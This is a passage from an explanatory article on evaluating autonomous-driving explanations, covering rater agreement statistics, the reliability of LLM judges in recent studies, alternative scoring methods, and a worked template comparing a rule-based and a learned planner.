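Some researchers avoid averages by using rank tests, which use only the order of the ratings, but these tests don't solve the problem of unequal spreads. Zimmerman found in *Inflation of Type I Error Rates by Unequal Variances* that unequal spreads can greatly increase false positives in both the t-test and a common rank test, even when the groups are the same size. *The illusory promise of the Aligned Rank Transform* reports that a more elaborate rank method fails on ratings with 5, 7 and 11 levels.

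### When raters correlate but never agree

Researchers often report the correlation between raters, which measures whether their scores rise and fall together. Two raters can correlate perfectly and never give the same score:

| Explanation | Rater 1 | Rater 2 | Gap in points | Gap in ranks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting for an oncoming car | 4 | 6 | 2 | 2.5 |
| Stopping for a red light | 5 | 7 | 2 | 3.5 |
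| Slowing for a cyclist | 6 | 8 | 2 | 3.5 |
| Passing a parked van | 7 | 9 | 2 | 2.5 |

The correlation is 1 because Rater 2's score is always two points higher than Rater 1's. If Rater 1 scored only the rule-based system's explanations and Rater 2 only the learned system's, the learned system would appear two points better even if the explanations were equally good.

Inter-rater agreement measures how far judges give the same item the same score, with a correction for chance. Weighted kappa and Krippendorff's alpha both have the form:

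agreement = 1 − observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance

A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more than chance would produce.

Weighted kappa compares two raters' scores and counts large gaps more heavily than small ones, often by squaring them. Every gap in the table is 2, so the observed disagreement, which is the average squared gap, is 4. To find the expected disagreement, the researcher pairs each of Rater 1's scores with each of Rater 2's, whichever explanation they belong to. The average squared gap over these 16 pairs is 6.5, so weighted kappa is 1 − 4 ÷ 6.5 = 0.38.

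Squaring the gaps again treats the labels as equally spaced numbers. Krippendorff's alpha has an ordinal version that uses ranks instead, and it also works with more than two raters and with missing scores. The eight scores in order are 4, 5, 6, 6, 7, 7, 8 and 9. Tied scores share the average of their ranks, so the ranks are 1, 2, 3.5, 3.5, 5.5, 5.5, 7 and 8. The average squared rank gap is 9.25 between two scores for the same explanation and 11.71 over all pairs of the eight scores. Alpha is therefore 1 − 9.25 ÷ 11.71 = 0.21.

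High agreement doesn't make the raters right, since the same fluent but false explanation may mislead all of them.

### Vague levels, narrow ranges and fatal faults

Raters may disagree because nobody has told them what a 6 means. Many scales describe only their lowest and highest scores. Even the detailed DriveLMM-o1 rubric describes its levels in pairs, so the judge has to decide what separates a 7 from an 8. Better instructions can help. In one of the datasets that Howcroft and Rieser used, texts that people had already rated were rated again, and the raters with more detailed instructions agreed more closely.

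Some raters use only 7, 8 and 9, which turns a ten-point scale into a three-point one. A difference of half a point then looks small but covers a quarter of the range they use. Agreement statistics also become unstable. If almost every explanation gets an 8, the disagreement expected by chance is tiny, so a few mismatches can bring alpha close to zero.

Length and order can also influence ratings. A long explanation may seem more thorough even if its extra sentences add nothing, and an average explanation may seem better right after a poor one. Researchers can test for the first effect by adding true but irrelevant sentences and checking whether the rating rises. They can reduce the second by giving each rater the explanations in a different random order.

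Averaging across criteria can also hide a dangerous error, as in the DriveLMM-o1 example with the invented pedestrian. Extra weight on safety may not fix this. Suppose an explanation overlooks a cyclist in the car's path, so it gets 1 on hazard recognition but 9 on the other eleven criteria. Its average is (11 × 9 + 1) ÷ 12 = 8.3, which is higher than that of an explanation that gets 8 on every criterion.

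Giving hazard recognition double weight lowers the first average to (11 × 9 + 2 × 1) ÷ 13 = 7.8. That explanation now scores below the one with straight 8s, but still above one with straight 7s that did mention the cyclist.

The same limit applies to a weighted score for vision-language models in *An interactive enhanced driving dataset for autonomous driving* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). The score covers four levels of questions about traffic. The hardest level, on what would have happened if a car had acted differently, gets 40% of the weight. A model that got zero on that level and answered everything else perfectly would score 0.6 out of 1.

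### How well do language models judge?

Human raters are slow and expensive, so researchers often use an LLM judge instead. Three studies from 2026 compared LLM judges with human raters and got quite different results.

Feng and colleagues used the language model GLM-4.7 to grade the hardest answers from 0 to 10. They asked three researchers with backgrounds in driving and traffic safety to score 100 of them. The researchers didn't know which model had written an answer or the score GLM-4.7 had given it. On average, GLM-4.7's scores had a correlation of 0.81 and a rank correlation of 0.78 with the researchers' scores, and differed from them by 1.22 points.

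The gap of 1.22 points is more informative than the correlation, but it is hard to interpret because Feng and colleagues don't report how closely the three researchers agreed with each other. GLM-4.7 would be about as good as another researcher if two researchers typically differed by 1.2 points, but much worse if they typically differed by 0.4.

Averaging over many answers would largely cancel out random errors of this size, but not a consistent preference for one model's style. The judge, GLM-4.7, graded a model from its own family, GLM-4.6V, which scored 1.91, while Seed-1.6-flash scored 1.53. That 0.38-point lead is less than a third of the judge's typical gap from the researchers' ratings. The check has no separate results for each model, so it can't rule out favouritism.

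An LLM judge agreed much better with people when it only had to answer yes or no. *Evaluating Video LLMs' Understanding of Corner Cases in Autonomous Driving* (Manalu, Hoang and colleagues, 2026) introduces DashBench, a set of 1,709 dashcam clips of unusual or dangerous events. Models describe each clip, and the language model DeepSeek-V3 decides whether the description matches a reference on the cause of the event, the road users responsible and the timing. On a random sample of responses, DeepSeek-V3's verdicts agreed with people's at an average kappa of 0.96, compared with 0.85 for Llama 3.1 and 0.54 for a panel of several language models.

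If the judge and the people each answer yes to 20% of descriptions, they would agree on 0.2² + 0.8² = 68% of them by chance. A kappa of 0.96 would then mean they disagree on about 1 description in 100, and a kappa of 0.54 would mean they disagree on about 15 in 100.

The figure of 0.96 may be slightly too high, because the team used the same sample to choose DeepSeek-V3 and to measure agreement. A fresh sample would give a fairer estimate. The judge also had an easier task than rating an explanation's overall quality, since it only had to compare two descriptions of an event. Like the DriveLMM-o1 judge, it couldn't check why a car acted as it did.

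The third study is about interviews with mathematics teachers, not driving, but its judge also had to assess interpretations instead of matching facts. In *How Trustworthy Are LLM-as-Judge Ratings for Interpretive Responses?*, Han, Shin and colleagues (2026) had five language models write one-sentence interpretations of what speakers meant. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored these sentences, and trained people rated a sample of 60.

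The judge's ranking of the five models had a correlation of 0.60 with the human ranking, which isn't statistically significant with so few models. People ranked GPT-5.1 first, while the judge ranked it third. Both put the same two models at the bottom, though in opposite orders. The human ranking is also uncertain, because it was based on only 12 sentences per model. The reliability of the ratings was only 0.49 to 0.55 for a single person and 0.74 to 0.78 for the average of three people.

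The judge also gave 59 of the 60 sentences the top score for coherence, so the score couldn't separate good interpretations from bad ones among those 59. Its explanations suggest that it treated coherence almost as a yes-or-no question about whether a sentence contained a contradiction.

Another weakness appears in individual cases, where the judge's scores sometimes differed sharply from people's. When an interviewer reacted with "oh my god, that's a lot", one model wrote that the interviewer was astonished. People gave this interpretation 4.89 out of 5, but the judge gave it 2 for faithfulness because the speaker hadn't stated it explicitly. The judge gave a 5 to another interpretation that people rated at 2.22, apparently because it stayed close to the topic of the original. A judge that scores this way might give a high score to a driving explanation that names the same objects as the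 reference but connects them wrongly.

Han and colleagues recommend using LLM judges to eliminate weak models and people to compare the rest. They also cite a 2025 study by Jiang and colleagues in which LLM judges of computer code gave inconsistent verdicts and were sensitive to the order of the answers. A researcher can check for order effects by swapping the answers and running the judge again. When DeepSeek-V3 judged DashBench responses in five runs, the standard deviation of the accuracy scores stayed below one percentage point. This shows that the scores were repeatable, but a judge that makes the same mistake every time would also have a low standard deviation.

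### Alternatives to a rating out of ten

Each alternative answers a narrower question than "how good is this explanation?", and most require more preparation.

| Method | What it can show | Main cost or weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Levels with written descriptions | How many explanations reach a described standard | Somebody has to write and test the descriptions |
| Pairwise choices | Which of two explanations people prefer | Both explanations may be bad |
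| Yes-or-no checks | How often explanations have a particular property | They ignore degrees of quality |
| Pass-or-fail gates | How often explanations contain a serious safety error | Rare errors need large samples |
| Task performance | Whether explanations help people predict or act | Researchers need participants and suitable scenes |
| Whole distributions | Where systems differ, including their worst cases | They may not produce a single winner |

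Pairwise choices avoid the question of what a 7 means. If people prefer system A's explanation in 60 of 100 pairs, the true share is probably between about 50% and 69%, so the result is weak evidence that people prefer A. The number of pairs to compare also grows quickly, reaching 45 for ten systems.

**Yes-or-no checks** are cheap, and Howcroft and Rieser suggest them when the differences between systems are large. If the differences turn out to be small, researchers will have paid for data that can't reveal them. The checks also need examples where the correct answer is no. Every clip in DashBench contains an unusual or dangerous event, so a model that always answered yes would score 100% for detection. GPT-5 reported such an event in 97.8% of clips, but its explanation matched the event in only 46.5%.

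A pass-or-fail gate rejects any explanation that makes a dangerous mistake, such as overlooking a cyclist, however well it scores on style and other criteria. But a small sample can miss failures. If 3% of a system's explanations failed, a random sample of 100 would contain no failures about 5% of the time.

A gate also needs an accurate judge. Suppose 10 of 1,000 explanations contain a fatal error, and the judge catches all 10 but wrongly fails 2% of the other 990. It will then fail about 30 explanations, about 20 of them sound. People should therefore review the failures before anyone publishes a failure rate.

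Task performance depends on the reader as well as the explanation. An experienced driver may predict the car's next move without reading an explanation. A study therefore needs a group that sees no explanation, in addition to scenes that distinguish the true cause from a plausible false one.

### A template for comparing two systems

Suppose a team wants to compare the explanations of a rule-based planner and a learned planner. It chooses 200 scenes before seeing any explanations and runs both planners in all of them. The figures below are invented. The team measures four things:

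1. **Cause.** It removes the stated cause from the scene and reruns the planner that made the decision. The explanation passes if the decision changes. If something else would also have stopped the car, such as a red light as well as a pedestrian, the team removes that from both runs first.
2. **Hazards.** An explanation fails if it leaves out or invents a hazard that should affect the car's next move. Two people decide independently, and a third settles disagreements.
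3. **Clarity.** Three raters, who don't know which system wrote an explanation, choose one of four levels. At level 1, a reader can't tell what the car is doing. At level 2, the action is clear but the reason isn't. At level 3, both are clear. At level 4, the reader can also tell what would change the decision. The team uses the median of the three ratings.
4. **Prediction.** Sixty people read explanations from each system and predict what the car would do in altered scenes. Another 60 see no explanations.

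The last column gives a 95% range, which shows roughly how large or small the true difference could be.

| Result | Rule-based planner | Learned planner | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cause passes the rerun test | 188 of 200 (94%) | 150 of 200 (75%) | Rule-based 19 points higher (12 to 26) |
| Explanation fails the hazard gate | 6 of 200 (3%) | 14 of 200 (7%) | Rule-based 4 points lower (−0.3 to 8.3) |
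| Explanations at clarity levels 1, 2, 3, 4 | 10, 60, 90, 40 | 4, 26, 100, 70 | Learned ahead at every threshold |
| Readers predict correctly (59% without explanations) | 78% | 66% | Rule-based 12 points higher (6 to 18) |

The report should also state how closely the raters agreed on clarity, for example as an ordinal alpha of 0.71, and how many times they disagreed about hazards. If an LLM judge did any of the scoring, the report should name the model, print its instructions and compare its verdicts with people's on a separate sample for each system.

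In this example, the learned planner's explanations are clearer, and that conclusion doesn't depend on the labels. At level 1, the shares are 2% for the learned planner and 5% for the rule-based planner. They are 15% and 35% at level 2 or below, and 65% and 80% at level 3 or below. The learned planner has the smaller share at every threshold, so its ratings stochastically dominate the rule-based planner's. When the team converts these shares into positions on a standard normal curve, the gaps at the three thresholds are 0.41, 0.65 and 0.46 standard deviations. An ordered-probit model with equal spreads would put the learned planner about half a standard deviation ahead on clarity.

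The rule-based planner's explanations more often name a cause that affected the decision and help readers more with predictions. The difference in hazard errors could be due to chance, because its range includes zero.

The team could report all of this without calculating an overall score. To calculate one, the team would have to decide how much clarity makes up for a false cause, and a passenger and a crash investigator would probably disagree about that. The results would apply only to these two systems, not to rule-based and learned planners in general. The team should publish the 20 explanations that failed the hazard gate, and their scenes, so that others can check whether the failures have a common cause.
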